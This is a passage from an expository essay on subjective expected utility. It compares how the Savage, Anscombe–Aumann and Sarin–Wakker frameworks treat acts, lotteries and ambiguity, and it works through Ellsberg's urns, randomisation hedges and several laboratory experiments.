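People also violate monotonicity for reasons unrelated to how they feel about an event. Allais's lottery ℓ pays 500 million francs with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. Someone who values certainty might prefer [100, 100] to [ℓ, 100], since the first guarantees 100 million. She might also prefer [ℓ, 0] to [100, 0], since neither guarantees a prize. If she finds ℓ at least as good as a sure 100, her first preference violates monotonicity, and if she doesn't, her second does. *An Experimental Test of the Anscombe–Aumann Monotonicity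 Axiom* reports three experiments that adapt Allais's problem to two-stage acts. Laboratory subjects often and systematically violated a condition that monotonicity implies. Online workers, who faced a natural source of uncertainty rather than an artificial one, did the same.

### A utility function that takes lotteries as its argument

In the formula V(f) = w × U(f(s)) + w′ × U(f(t)), the utility function is defined over lotteries, while Savage's is defined over prizes. Chu and Halpern show that this difference in form is small. If we treat each lottery as a consequence and U as the utility function on consequences, then a horse lottery is a function from states to consequences, like any of Savage's acts, and its value is the ordinary expected utility of those consequences. Horse lotteries are therefore a special case of acts, and every decision rule for them has a counterpart among rules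 for acts.

This is a point about the form of the theory, and it does not make Anscombe and Aumann's theorem a special case of Savage's. A race with two horses has only two states, so Savage's P6 fails whatever the consequences are. Anscombe and Aumann divide up the consequences instead of the states, which lets them find lotteries slightly better or slightly worse than a given one.

Nor does calling a lottery a consequence settle how to value it. Take Dora, who deducts 0.2 × q × (1 − q) for a chance q of getting nothing, and suppose that she, like Clara, gives s a probability of 0.25. There are two ways to value [coin flip, €50]:

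| | Clara | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Value each outcome as a lottery, then average over the horses | 0.575 | 0.5625 |
| Multiply out to 12.5% of €100, 75% of €50 and 12.5% of nothing, then value that lottery | 0.575 | about 0.553 |

For Clara the two calculations must agree, because U is an average of the utilities of the prizes. Dora values the coin flip at only 0.45. If lotteries count as consequences, she can still maximise expected utility over the race, since Savage's theory puts no restrictions on consequences. But she violates Anscombe and Aumann's independence axiom, which applies to the wheel as well as the race. In their theory, then, we can always rebuild the function on lotteries from three numbers.

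### What the wheel makes easier

The theorem works with two horses, or with the two states of the omelet problem. Wakker's trade-off method also allows two states, but it can't help the cook, because it needs outcomes between a five-egg omelet and a six-egg one, and there are none. A wheel can give him a 40% chance of a six-egg omelet and a five-egg one otherwise, or a 41% chance, and so on. The cook can use these lotteries to measure his probability that the egg is good, without any money changing hands.

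The proofs are also much shorter than Savage's. Several other statisticians and economists thought of adding a wheel at about the same time. Sarin and Wakker list Herman Rubin in 1949, David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick in 1954, Herman Chernoff also in 1954, and John Pratt, Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer in 1964.

Mixing acts is also useful to theorists who reject expected utility. Most theories of ambiguity since the 1980s have started from Fishburn's axioms and weakened independence. The proof above uses only two facts about the outcomes, that we can mix them and that U is linear. Duarte (2026), in *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation*, replaces the lotteries with the mathematical objects that physicists use for the possible results of a quantum measurement, and gets a similar formula.

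### What the wheel assumes

Clara has to accept the wheel's probabilities, and they must stay the same whichever horse wins. The notation leaves the second requirement implicit, so it is easy to miss. Bastianello and Vergopoulos make it explicit with a version of the theorem that uses only bets on a single prize.

Suppose a third horse, r, joins the race, and Clara now finds a bet on s as good as a 20% ticket and a bet on t as good as a 30% ticket. A bet that pays if either s or t wins is as good as some g-ticket, and we want to show that g is 50%. Toss a fair coin that has no connection with the race or the wheel, and compare two bets:

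- The first pays €100 if s or t wins and the coin lands heads. It is as good as a ticket with a chance of g/2.
- The second pays €100 if s wins and the coin lands heads, or if t wins and it lands tails.

Both bets give Clara a 50% chance of €100 if s or t wins and no chance if r wins, so she is indifferent between them. In the second bet, if the coin lands heads, we can replace "s wins" with a spin of the wheel that has a 20% chance of winning. If it lands tails, we can replace "t wins" with a spin that has a 30% chance. Her total chance is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 25%, so g/2 = 25% and g = 50%.

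The replacement is justified only if Clara learns nothing about the race from how the coin landed. If the owner of s had rigged the coin to land heads whenever his horse won, she would find s much more likely after seeing heads, and the 20% spin would no longer be a fair exchange.

The theory also assumes that people maximise expected utility when they know the probabilities, which Allais's problem already gave reason to doubt. If they don't, the measurement of their beliefs can be wrong. Suppose someone thinks s has a 25% chance and t a 75% chance, and she uses these numbers correctly in valuing bets on horses. But she distrusts roulette wheels and treats a stated chance p as if it were p². She will find the bet on s as good as a roulette ticket with a 50% chance of winning, because 0.5² = 0.25, and the bet on t as good as a ticket with a chance of about 87%. An analyst who reads her probabilities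 off the wheel will get numbers that add up to 1.37 instead of 1, so he will at least notice that something is wrong.

In a 2001 draft of *A Subjective Spin on Roulette Wheels*, Paolo Ghirardato and his co-authors gave this kind of distortion as a reason for doing without the wheel. In the published paper, Ghirardato, Maccheroni and colleagues (2003) define a mixture of two acts from a person's preferences alone, and show that it obeys the same algebra as a mixture made with a wheel. Frida's choices show why this might work. They put €100 halfway in utility between €0 and €400, so for her a sure €100 can replace a coin flip between the other two, and nobody has to state a probability. The method requires prizes varied enough to contain such midpoints, so the cook would still need a wheel.

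Finally, Clara has to rank acts that nobody will ever offer her, such as a 37% ticket if s wins and a 12% chance of €50 if t wins, and it is hard to see how she would have formed a view about them. Duarte quotes Aumann's opinion that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory.

We can relax completeness by allowing Clara a range of probabilities. Suppose she will say only that the probability of s is between 20% and 40%. The act [coin flip, €50] is then worth between 0.56 and 0.58. She prefers it to a 55% ticket and prefers a 59% ticket to it, but she has no ranking between it and a 57% ticket. Likewise, in Duarte's theorem, one act is at least as good as another exactly when every function in a family of utility functions gives it at least as high a value. But even if the person's preferences as a whole do not depend on the state, individual functions in the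 family may. Duarte therefore has to add a condition on the functions themselves to ensure that each one splits into probabilities for the states and a single way of valuing outcomes.

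## Sarin and Wakker's return to prizes

In Anscombe and Aumann's theory the roulette wheel has two uses. An analyst uses it to measure Clara's probabilities and utilities, and an act can yield a spin of the wheel as its outcome. Sarin and Wakker showed that only the first use is needed. In their theory a person ranks lotteries, ranks acts, and compares the two, but every act yields a prize. The utility function takes only prizes as input, as Savage's does, but their theory works even when the race has only two or three horses.

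### An interview in three steps

Sarin and Wakker modelled their axioms on the way decision analysts interview clients. In their example, three horses run and exactly one wins. A client, whom we can call Greta, may stake $1 on horse 1, which returns $10 if it wins, stake $1 on horse 2, which returns $2, or keep her dollar. Her net gains are:

| Option | Horse 1 wins | Horse 2 wins | Horse 3 wins |
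|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on horse 1 | $9 | −$1 | −$1 |
| Bet on horse 2 | −$1 | $1 | −$1 |
| No bet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The interviewer first finds Greta's utilities for the four prizes, using only the wheel. The interviewer sets the utility of losing $1 at 0 and the utility of gaining $9 at 1. Suppose Greta finds $0 as good as a 12% chance of gaining $9, with a loss of $1 otherwise, and finds a gain of $1 as good as the same gamble with a 23% chance of gaining $9. Her utilities for $0 and $1 are then 0.12 and 0.23.

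To elicit Greta's probabilities, the interviewer next picks two prizes, say a gain of $1 and a loss of $1, and offers her a bet that yields the gain if horse 1 wins and the loss otherwise. Greta compares the bet with lotteries over the same two prizes and is indifferent when the lottery's chance of the gain is 10%. The same comparison gives 55% for horse 2 and 35% for horse 3.

Finally, the interviewer replaces each act with the lottery that gives the same prizes with the matched probabilities, and calculates its expected utility. The bet on horse 1 becomes a 10% chance of $9, which is worth 0.10. The bet on horse 2 becomes a 55% chance of $1, which is worth 0.55 × 0.23 = 0.1265. Not betting is worth 0.12, so Greta should bet on horse 2.

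### The axioms

The interview gives sensible advice only if Greta's answers fit together. Sarin and Wakker's axioms say what this requires:

1. Ordering, for acts and lotteries together.
2. Monotonicity: a bet between the two fixed prizes is never better than the better prize for certain, and never worse than the worse one.
3. Independence, for lotteries only.
4. Continuity, for lotteries only.
5. Additivity: if two events cannot both occur, the wheel has two separate sectors that match them, and the two sectors together match the event that either occurs.
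6. Probabilistic beliefs: an act is as good as a lottery that yields the same prizes on sectors that match the act's events.

Ordering, independence and continuity give Greta a utility function on prizes by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Additivity makes her 10%, 55% and 35% add up to 100%. It also lets the interviewer check her answers, since she must be indifferent between a bet that pays if horse 1 or horse 2 wins and a 65% chance of the same prize. The sixth axiom justifies replacing acts with lotteries. All the axioms hold exactly when Greta maximises expected utility over all her options.

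The cautious Mr. Smith, who gives his wife an even chance of surviving and values money at its square root if she dies, shows what the sixth axiom adds. If the wheel is independent of the operation, a sure €100 is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55 to him, and a sure €25 is worth 15. A bet of €100 on her survival is worth 50, so it matches a 10/11 chance on the wheel. A bet of €100 on her death is worth 5 and matches a 1/11 chance. The two chances add up to 1, so he satisfies additivity. But an act that yields €100 if she lives and €25 if she dies is worth 50 + 2.5 = 52.5 to him, while the matched lottery is worth only 10/11 × 55 + 1/11 × 15, or about 51.4, so he violates the sixth axiom.

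The probabilistic beliefs axiom plays the same role as monotonicity over lotteries in Anscombe and Aumann, and it also fails to rule out this kind of state-dependent utility. If Mr. Smith would value money exactly half as much after his wife's death, he still satisfies all six axioms, and the interviewer will wrongly conclude that he gives her a two-thirds chance of surviving.

Sarin and Wakker avoid Anscombe and Aumann's assumption that the wheel's probabilities stay the same whichever horse wins. No option in their single-stage theory combines a race with a spin, so they don't need to assume anything about how the two are connected.

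### Fewer imaginary options

Greta's interview used her three real options, one simple bet on each horse, and lotteries over the four prizes. The theorem also needs the three bets that pay if either of two horses wins, to check additivity. One of these six simple bets, a gain of $1 if horse 2 wins and a loss of $1 otherwise, is really available to her.

Anscombe and Aumann's theory needs every assignment of the four prizes to the three horses. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of these acts, so Sarin and Wakker's figure of 81 looks like a slip. Most of the acts are fanciful. For example, one gains Greta $9 whichever horse wins, and no bookmaker would sell it. The theory also needs all of the infinitely many assignments of lotteries to horses, and the 1963 version adds lotteries over those assignments.

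The interviewer can add other acts, such as bets that gain $9 on one horse and $0 on the others, to test whether Greta's probabilities change with the stakes.

We still have to imagine a wheel that can deliver every prize. This is easy when the prizes are a few dollars. But if Mr. Smith's prize is "€100 and a living wife", no wheel can give him a 30% chance of it. Including his wife's survival in the prize therefore causes the same trouble here as it did for Savage's constant acts.

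### Are the axioms too close to the conclusion?

A critic could say that the additivity axiom simply restates that probabilities add up, and that the sixth axiom restates that only probabilities matter. Sarin and Wakker expected this complaint, and they answer first that their axioms are stated only in terms of preferences, which is all a theorem of this kind requires. An experimenter could offer Greta the bets and see whether she violates additivity.

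They also prove a second theorem, which replaces both axioms with a single one called **event dominance**. It extends stochastic dominance to comparisons of an act with a lottery. For each prize except the worst, Greta compares a bet on the event that yields it in the act with a bet on the sector that yields it in the lottery. If she never prefers the bet on the sector, she must find the act at least as good as the lottery. If she also strictly prefers the bet on the event for at least one of these prizes, she must strictly prefer the act. The same holds with the act and the lottery swapped. The theorem also needs a slightly stronger form of continuity, which covers an act that lies between two lotteries.

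To see how additivity follows, suppose a person matches horse s with 25% and horse t with 60% in a race between the two. Compare two options:

- an act that yields €100 if s wins and €100 if t wins
- a lottery that yields €100 on a 25% sector, €100 on a separate 60% sector, and nothing on the rest of the wheel

Each event matches its sector, so by event dominance in both directions she is indifferent between the act and the lottery. But the act gives her €100 for sure and the lottery gives her an 85% chance of €100, so she can't be indifferent between them.

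Matches that add up to more than 100% lead to a similar contradiction. If she matches s with 60% and t with 50%, the sectors do not fit on the wheel, so we use sectors of 60% and 40%. She would rather bet on t than on the 40% sector, so event dominance requires her to prefer the act, even though this time both options pay €100 for sure.

Event dominance seems more innocuous than additivity, but both theorems reach the same conclusion, so it is no weaker once the other axioms are in place. Someone who trusts wheels more than horses might consider a bet on either of two evenly matched horses equivalent to only a 40% chance on the wheel, which violates both event dominance and additivity. She could reply that a bet on either horse is uncertain, but holding both bets removes the uncertainty. The second theorem makes the assumption easier to accept, but she still has a reason to reject it.

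### Translating two-stage acts back into prizes

Sarin and Wakker hoped that other theorists would also drop the two-stage set-up, but most kept it. Two-stage theories assume expected utility over lotteries and monotonicity, and experiments have contradicted both. When a test uses two-stage acts, a failed prediction might therefore have nothing to do with unknown probabilities. Trautmann and Wakker (2018), in *Making the Anscombe-Aumann approach to ambiguity suitable for descriptive applications*, found a way to test these theories without showing anyone a two-stage act.

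Their method replaces each lottery inside an act with a sum of money. If Clara finds the coin flip in [coin flip, €50] as good as €40, the act becomes [€40, €50], and the experimenter asks her only about this new act.

To find the €40, the experimenter offers Clara two options, each with a 20% chance of the best prize and a 20% chance of the worst. With the remaining 60% chance, one option gives the coin flip and the other gives a sum of money, which the experimenter varies until Clara is indifferent. The experimenter avoids a direct choice between the coin flip and a sure sum because people tend to depart from expected utility when one option is certain.

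The resulting ranking of two-stage acts is that of Clara's "AA twin", Trautmann and Wakker's term for an idealised person who agrees with her about one-stage options and satisfies the two doubtful assumptions about two-stage ones. They admit that the extra prizes complicate the lotteries and that the experimenter has to translate every two-stage act in this way.

### Midpoints without a wheel

All of these methods require a person to accept the wheel's probabilities. Ghirardato and colleagues avoid using those probabilities by finding, for any two prizes, a third prize that lies halfway between them in utility. Ghirardato and Pennesi (2018), in *A general theory of subjective mixtures*, trace the intuition to von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. If you toss the coin twice, heads then tails is as likely as tails then heads, whatever the bias.

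Frida thinks horse s is twice as likely to win as horse t, and her utilities for €0, €100 and €400 are 0, 1 and 2. Imagine that the race could be run twice, and compare two bets:

| Winners | Chance | First bet | Second bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, then s | 4/9 | €400 | €400 |
| s, then t | 2/9 | €400 | €100 |
| t, then s | 2/9 | €0 | €100 |
| t, then t | 1/9 | €0 | €0 |

The bets differ only in the two middle rows, which are equally likely. If Frida is indifferent between the bets, replacing prizes of €400 and €0 with two prizes of €100 must make no difference to her, so her utility for €100 is halfway between her utilities for €0 and €400. We only need to know that the two rows are equally likely, not that each has a chance of 2/9.

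The race runs only once, so the analyst replaces the second race with sums of money. If s wins the first race, the second bet leaves Frida with €400 on s and €100 on t. Suppose she finds this as good as €278 for certain, as she would if her utility were a tenth of the square root of the sum. If t wins the first race, she has €100 on s and €0 on t, which she finds as good as €44. The first bet pays €400 if s wins and €0 if t wins. The analyst therefore asks whether she is indifferent between [€400, €0] and [€278, €44]. She is, because both have an expected utility of 4/3.

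The analyst can reach any proportion by finding midpoints of midpoints. For example, the utility midpoint of €100 and €400 is €225, which is a quarter of the way down from €400 to €0 in utility. He can then mix acts horse by horse, as with the wheel, but an equal mixture of [€400, €0] and [€0, €400] is now [€100, €100] instead of a coin flip for €400. Anscombe and Aumann's axioms therefore carry over when the only outcomes are prizes.

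In exchange, the set of prizes must have no gaps in utility, which rules out the cook's omelets. The person must also rank every act with finitely many prizes, including the fanciful ones that Greta's interview avoided. For at least one event, she must rank some bet on it above the bet's worse prize and below its better one. The weight she puts on an event in simple bets must not depend on the stakes.

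Ghirardato and Pennesi show that the method can give the wrong midpoint when an event's weight depends on the prizes. In their example, a person values money at face value and gives an event a weight of 0.3 when the better prize is at most 5. Above 5, the weight falls as the prize grows, to 0.28 for a prize of 6. The midpoint of 6 and 2 should be 4, but the method gives 3.84. They also show that the weight has to be stable for only one event, so the method works for many theories that the 2003 version excluded.

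The method has an advantage over the wheel because it does not assume expected utility for lotteries. Dora values a coin flip for €100 or nothing at only 0.45, so a theorist who uses the wheel to mix €100 and €0 gets that value for her, while the midpoint is worth exactly 0.5. Theorists still use the method. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) builds its mixtures from preference midpoints and uses the same idea to define a prize worth twice as much as another.

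*Subjective Expected Utility Through Stochastic Independence* (Grabisch, Monet and Vergopoulos, 2023) instead replaces the wheel with a second source of uncertainty with no stated probabilities. It defines independence between the two sources in terms of preferences.

### Bets with oneself

Students often guess before an exam how their result will compare with some target. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, treats such guesses as private bets and uses them in place of the wheel. A bet on act f pays if the final result is no better than f. The better f is, the more the bet is worth, so the utility of f can serve as the bet's value. Castagnoli and Li Calzi's benchmark uses a similar idea.

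A **psychological gamble** divides a stake of at most 1 among several such bets. Its value is the sum of the acts' utilities, each multiplied by the stake on that act. Psychological gambles can mix acts without a randomising device, because half a stake on f and half on g is a mixture of the two.

Cassese starts with two functions, V on acts and u on prizes. Each gamble has one value before the race, which comes from V, and another once the winner is known, which comes from u and the prizes the acts have yielded. V and u are **coherent** if, whenever one gamble is worth at least as much as another no matter which horse wins, it is also worth at least as much before the race.

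Suppose V assigns 0.25 to a bet that pays €100 if horse s wins and 0.6 to a bet that pays €100 if horse t wins, while both V and u assign 1 to a sure €100 and 0 to nothing. Half a stake on each bet is worth 0.5 whichever horse wins, because one of the bets pays €100. Half a stake on a sure €100 is also worth 0.5 whichever horse wins. Coherence requires the two gambles to have the same value before the race, but the first is worth 0.125 + 0.3 = 0.425 and the second 0.5, so V and u are not coherent. Cassese proves that they are coherent exactly when V is the expected value of u for some probabilities, apart from a possible extra term for acts with unbounded utility. This term, which Cassese calls a bubble, vanishes under a further continuity condition.

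The theorem needs very few acts, so nobody has to rank every conceivable one. There must be two sure prizes, one better than the other. It must be possible to substitute either for an act's prize on certain events, and the better prize must never make the act worse. The set of prizes can have gaps, and the number of states can be finite or infinite.

The drawback is that the theory assumes numerical V and u, whereas Savage derived such numbers from preferences. The rule for valuing gambles is also linear by definition, and V's exact values matter, not just how they rank acts. If V gives the bets on s and t the values 0.25 and 0.75, it passes the test above. Squaring every value leaves the ranking of acts unchanged, but the bets then have values 0.0625 and 0.5625, and V fails the test.

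Cassese therefore also asks when a ranking of acts has at least one numerical version coherent with u. The answer resembles the principle in finance that no set of trades should produce a sure profit. Roughly, there must be no set of swaps, each for an act the person likes better, that together leave her no better off whichever horse wins. The condition takes the utilities of the prizes as given and otherwise refers only to her ranking of acts. In one reading, which Cassese takes from Itzhak Gilboa and Larry Samuelson, V belongs to an agent who chooses among acts, and u belongs to an employer who judges the choices by the prizes they bring.

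## Where the choice changes predictions, with an urn and a coin

Savage, Anscombe and Aumann, and Sarin and Wakker disagree about what an act should yield, but anyone who satisfies their axioms maximises expected utility, so their theories predict the same choices. The predictions are no longer the same for people who treat unknown odds differently from known ones.

### Ellsberg's urns

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg asked his readers to imagine two urns of coloured balls. One holds 50 blue and 50 yellow balls. The other holds 100 balls, each blue or yellow, in unknown proportions. Hugo can win €100 by guessing the colour of a ball drawn from one of the urns. He doesn't mind which colour he bets on, but he would rather bet on the urn with the known contents.

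No probabilities fit his preferences. If he prefers a 50% ticket to a bet on blue from the unknown urn, his probability for blue must be below 1/2, and for the same reason, so must his probability for yellow. But the ball has to be one or the other, so the two probabilities should add up to 1.

Economists call uncertainty about events whose probabilities a person does not know **ambiguity**, and they would call Hugo ambiguity-averse. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, cite a survey of 39 experiments of this kind in which, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects were ambiguity-averse.

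A fair coin can take the place of the known urn. Hugo then has four simple bets:

| Bet | Heads, blue | Heads, yellow | Tails, blue | Tails, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | €100 | €100 | €0 | €0 |
| Blue | €100 | €0 | €100 | €0 |
| Yellow | €0 | €100 | €0 | €100 |
| Tails | €0 | €0 | €100 | €100 |

The bets on heads and on blue both pay €100 in the first column and €0 in the last. Under Savage's P2, these shared prizes should not affect the choice between the two bets. Swapping them turns the bet on heads into the bet on yellow and the bet on blue into the bet on tails, so anyone who prefers heads to blue must also prefer yellow to tails. Hugo prefers heads to blue but tails to yellow, which violates P2.

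### Two theories for unknown odds

The economist David Schmeidler kept utilities for outcomes but replaced probabilities with weights that need not add up as probabilities do. These weights form a **capacity**: the impossible event gets 0, the certain event gets 1, and no event gets less weight than an event it contains. Hugo might give blue and yellow weights of 0.4 each, although "blue or yellow" has a weight of 1.

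With such weights we can't simply multiply and add, because the total would depend on how we divided up the events. Schmeidler used a method of averaging that goes back to the French mathematician Gustave Choquet. It starts from the utility of the worst prize. For each step up to a better prize, it adds the gain in utility multiplied by the weight of the event that the person gets at least that prize. Suppose Hugo has the same utilities as Clara, 0 for nothing, 0.6 for €50 and 1 for €100. An act that yields €100 if the ball is blue and €50 if it is yellow is worth

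0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76.

Under **Choquet expected utility**, the act with the two prizes exchanged is also worth 0.76. The two values add up to 1.52, but with probabilities that add up to 1 they would have to add up to 1.6.

In **maxmin expected utility**, which Schmeidler developed with Itzhak Gilboa, a person has a set of probabilities instead of one, and values each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. If Hugo thinks the probability of blue could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on blue and a bet on yellow are each worth 0.4 to him. The act that pays €100 on blue and €50 on yellow is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76, as before.

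Schmeidler showed that this agreement holds more generally. A capacity is **convex** if the weights of any two events add up to no more than the weight of their union plus the weight of their overlap. For a convex capacity, the Choquet value of an act is its lowest expected utility over all the probabilities that give every event at least its weight. The theories can differ for other capacities and other sets of probabilities.

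Both theories appeared in 1989, formulated with acts that yield lotteries. Schmeidler started from Fishburn's version of Anscombe and Aumann's axioms and restricted independence to mixtures of acts whose results never change in opposite directions between two states. The results of a bet on blue and a bet on yellow do change in opposite directions, so mixing the bets can remove uncertainty, and Hugo may value the mixture more than either bet. Schmeidler defined an ambiguity-averse person as one who, when two acts are equally good, finds any mixture of them at least as good as either.

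Gilboa had already derived Choquet expected utility in 1987 in Savage's set-up, where acts yield prizes. For bets on the urn alone, it doesn't matter which derivation we use. But Schmeidler's definition of aversion relies on mixtures, and a person can mix two bets by flipping a coin.

### Letting a coin choose the colour

In a reply to Ellsberg the same year, Howard Raiffa pointed out that someone who dislikes betting on the unknown urn can toss a fair coin and bet on blue after heads and on yellow after tails. If 30 of the urn's 100 balls are blue, this **hedge** wins with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, and the probability is the same for any other number of blue balls. Raiffa hoped that the hedge would shake people's confidence in choices like Hugo's. But Hugo could accept the calculation and still dislike a plain bet on blue, in which case he should be keen to toss the coin.

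Suppose first that acts yield lotteries, so the ball's colour is the event and the coin flip is part of the outcome. The hedge then gives Hugo a coin flip for €100 whether the ball is blue or yellow, and so does the bet on heads. The two bets are therefore the same act, so Hugo must value the hedge at 0.5, more than the 0.4 he gives to a bet on either colour.

If acts yield prizes, the events have to include the coin's outcome, as in the table above. The hedge pays in the first and last columns, so its value is the weight Hugo gives to those two columns together. He can trust the coin completely, giving heads and tails a weight of 0.5 each, and still value the hedge at 0.4.

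Eichberger and Kelsey (1996), in *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, turned this observation into a theorem. People whose beliefs do not add up as probabilities do may strictly prefer to randomise when acts yield lotteries. In a theory like Savage's, they are indifferent to randomising unless they prefer one randomising device to another with the same probabilities.

Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015) later reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*. Suppose Hugo tosses the coin first. He was indifferent between blue and yellow before the toss, and the coin tells him nothing about the urn, so he should still be indifferent whether it lands heads or tails. If he plans consistently, he should then see no advantage in letting the coin choose. They prove that dynamic consistency, which rules out plans that a person would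 later want to abandon, makes people indifferent to randomising in advance. A consistent person may still want to randomise after the uncertainty about the urn has resolved.

Monet and Vergopoulos point out that the hedge can be described in two ways. In the first, the coin decides which colour Hugo bets on. He should like this, because it replaces a bet at unknown odds with something safer. In the second, the ball decides whether he bets on heads or on tails. He has reason to dislike this, because it makes the choice between two bets at known odds depend on an urn with unknown contents. With acts that yield lotteries, only the first description can influence him.

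Their own theory reverses the order, first valuing the bet Hugo holds after each result of the toss and then averaging over the coin. The hedge is a bet on blue after heads and a bet on yellow after tails. Each bet is worth 0.4, so the hedge is also worth 0.4.

The two theories also predict different trading. Suppose an asset pays €100 if the hedge wins, and Hugo values money at face value. In Schmeidler's theory he would buy it for anything below €50 and sell it for anything above €50. In Monet and Vergopoulos's theory he would pay at most €40 for it. He would sell it only for at least €60, because he would then owe €100 if the hedge won, and he gives a weight of only 0.4 to the hedge losing. Between €40 and €60 he would neither buy nor sell.

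One objection to valuing the hedge at 0.4 is that, if the coin is fair and unconnected with the urn, the hedge wins half the time whatever the urn contains. Anyone who values it below 0.5 must either ignore this calculation or suspect a connection, for example that blue is unlikely after heads and yellow is unlikely after tails. Peter Klibanoff proved in 2001 that a Choquet maximiser whose acts yield prizes, and who treats the coin as truly independent of the urn, can't be averse to ambiguity. So Savage's set-up allows Hugo's low valuation only by leaving out the coin's independence from the urn, which most people would say they believe in.

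### Putting a price on the hedge

Adam Dominiak and Wendelin Schnedler ran the first experiment on whether ambiguity-averse people like to randomise, reported in *Attitudes towards Uncertainty and Randomization* (2009). In a Mannheim laboratory, 90 people, mostly students, valued tickets on a coin, on an urn with 10 white and 10 yellow balls, and on an urn with 20 white and yellow balls in unknown proportion. One ticket was a hedge that gave the holder a yellow ticket for the unknown urn if the coin landed heads and a white ticket if it landed tails.

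For each ticket, each subject made 20 choices between the ticket and a sure payment, which rose in equal steps from one choice to the next. The experimenters carried out all of these choices. Most experiments pay for a single choice picked at random, but the random pick is itself a lottery and could have interfered with the measurement.

Two subjects made inconsistent choices. Of the remaining 88, 48 were averse to ambiguity. The theories make clear predictions for the 29 of them who trusted the coin and valued the two colours equally:

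- Four valued the hedge more than a ticket on either colour, as theories with lotteries as outcomes predict.
- Sixteen valued it the same, as Eichberger and Kelsey's result predicts for acts that yield prizes.
- Nine valued it less, which neither approach predicts.

A winning ticket paid only 10 cents, and the steps between payments were coarse, so careless answers could account for some of the four and some of the nine. But if most of these people had wanted to randomise, far more than four should have valued the hedge above the colours, even with some careless answers.

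Dominiak and Schnedler suggest that the nine may dislike complicated tickets or losing control to a coin. They also checked whether people suspected a link between the coin and the urn. Valuations suggested such a link for 31% of the ambiguity-averse subjects who were indifferent to randomising and 20% of the ambiguity-neutral subjects, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### One choice among six bets

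Oechssler and Roomets (2020), in *Savage vs. Anscombe-Aumann*, designed a sharper test, in which the set-up with lotteries forbids certain choices whatever a person thinks of ambiguity. They put 24 blue and yellow marbles in a bag, and told subjects that any mix from 0 to 24 blue marbles was possible. Each subject chose one of six bets on a marble and a fair coin, and that was the only choice for money in the experiment. In the main version, which 93 students at the University of Arizona took part in, the bets paid as follows:

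| Bet | Heads, blue | Heads, yellow | Tails, blue | Tails, yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | $21 | $0 | $21 | $0 |
| Yellow | $0 | $21 | $0 | $21 |
| Heads | $20 | $20 | $0 | $0 |
| Tails | $0 | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| Hedge, blue with heads | $22 | $0 | $0 | $22 |
| Hedge, yellow with heads | $0 | $22 | $22 | $0 |

In the other version, with 31 students, the colour bets paid $22 and the hedges $21. The sheets listed the bets in random order as options A to F. At the end, volunteers drew the marble, showed it to everyone and then tossed the coin. This is the order assumed in two-stage acts, so a defender of the theory cannot attribute the result to reversal of order.

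If the coin belongs to the outcome, all four options are plain lotteries. Whichever marble comes up, each hedge gives a 50% chance of $22 and each coin bet gives a 50% chance of $20. Choosing a coin bet means taking a 50% chance of $20 when a 50% chance of $22 (or $21 in the other version) is available. No attitude to ambiguity could justify that, and weakening independence or monotonicity would not justify it either, because the only principle involved is that people prefer more money to less at the same odds.

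More than a third of the students chose a coin bet. Across the two versions combined, coin bets were more popular than either colour bets or hedges.

Savage's set-up can represent these choices, but expected utility rules them out. In every column of the table, exactly one of the two hedges wins, so anyone with probabilities must give at least one of them a chance of 1/2 or better. If she trusts the coin, she prefers that hedge to a coin bet. So Clara would never choose a coin bet, however we describe her options. The two set-ups give different predictions only for people who don't maximise expected utility.

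Oechssler and Roomets's example of such a person is a Choquet maximiser who values dollars at face value. Her capacity gives these weights:

- 0.1 to each single column
- 0.5 to the two heads columns together, and 0.5 to the two tails columns
- 0.2 to any other pair of columns
- 0.6 to any three columns

She values a bet on heads at 0.5 × 20 = 10 and a hedge at 0.2 × 22 = 4.4, so she takes the coin bet. She is unusually wary, but someone much less distrustful would also prefer the coin bet to the $22 hedge, as long as their weight on the hedge is below 10/22, or about 0.45. Hugo, with a weight of 0.4, would value the hedge at 8.8 and the bet on heads at 10.

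Suppose every student preferred a colour bet or a hedge and marked a coin bet only by mistake. Suppose also that a student who made a mistake was equally likely to mark any of the other five bets, two of which are always coin bets. Then 5/6 of the students would have had to make a mistake for a third of all students to mark coin bets.

The students' written explanations are also evidence against carelessness. Oechssler and Roomets asked them how they had decided, and three other students coded the answers without help. Students who mentioned known and unknown odds were about 43 percentage points more likely to choose a coin bet, other things being equal. Those who said all the outcomes were equally likely were about 44 points less likely to choose one. Students who showed ambiguity aversion in a hypothetical question about another urn were about 19 points more likely to choose a coin bet.

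But the students did not write as if they thought in terms of Savage's four columns. Fewer than 5% discussed combinations of coin and marble, and most wrote about the two separately. Some may have chosen a coin bet because it was easiest to understand, and paid a dollar or two for the simplicity. The experiment tested the framework with lotteries, and that framework failed. Oechssler and Roomets warn that this is not evidence for Savage's framework, because no choice among the six could have contradicted it.

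A defender of that framework could include the coin in the description of the events and reserve lotteries for another device, such as a wheel. The framework would then permit the students' choices, but its defender would have to explain why a wheel counts as a lottery and a fair coin doesn't.

Changing when people learn about the coin doesn't seem to help either. Monet and Vergopoulos describe an experiment, published by Oechssler, Holger Rau and Roomets in 2019, that offered colour bets and hedges and varied the order of the draw and the toss. Only about a third of the ambiguity-averse subjects chose a hedge, whatever the order.

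### A coin made from the urn

The Arizona test did not rule out Savage's framework, because the framework allowed subjects to see a connection between the coin and the marble. Kuzmics and colleagues ran an experiment at Washington University in St. Louis in which it is harder to defend the framework this way.

The experiment used one box with 49 white and 51 red balls and another with 100 balls, some green and some yellow in unknown proportion. A subject could bet $10 on white from the known box, or on green or yellow from the unknown one. Before the bet, a student drew two balls from the unknown box, putting the first back before drawing the second. Each subject wrote down in advance which bet to place after each of the four possible sequences.

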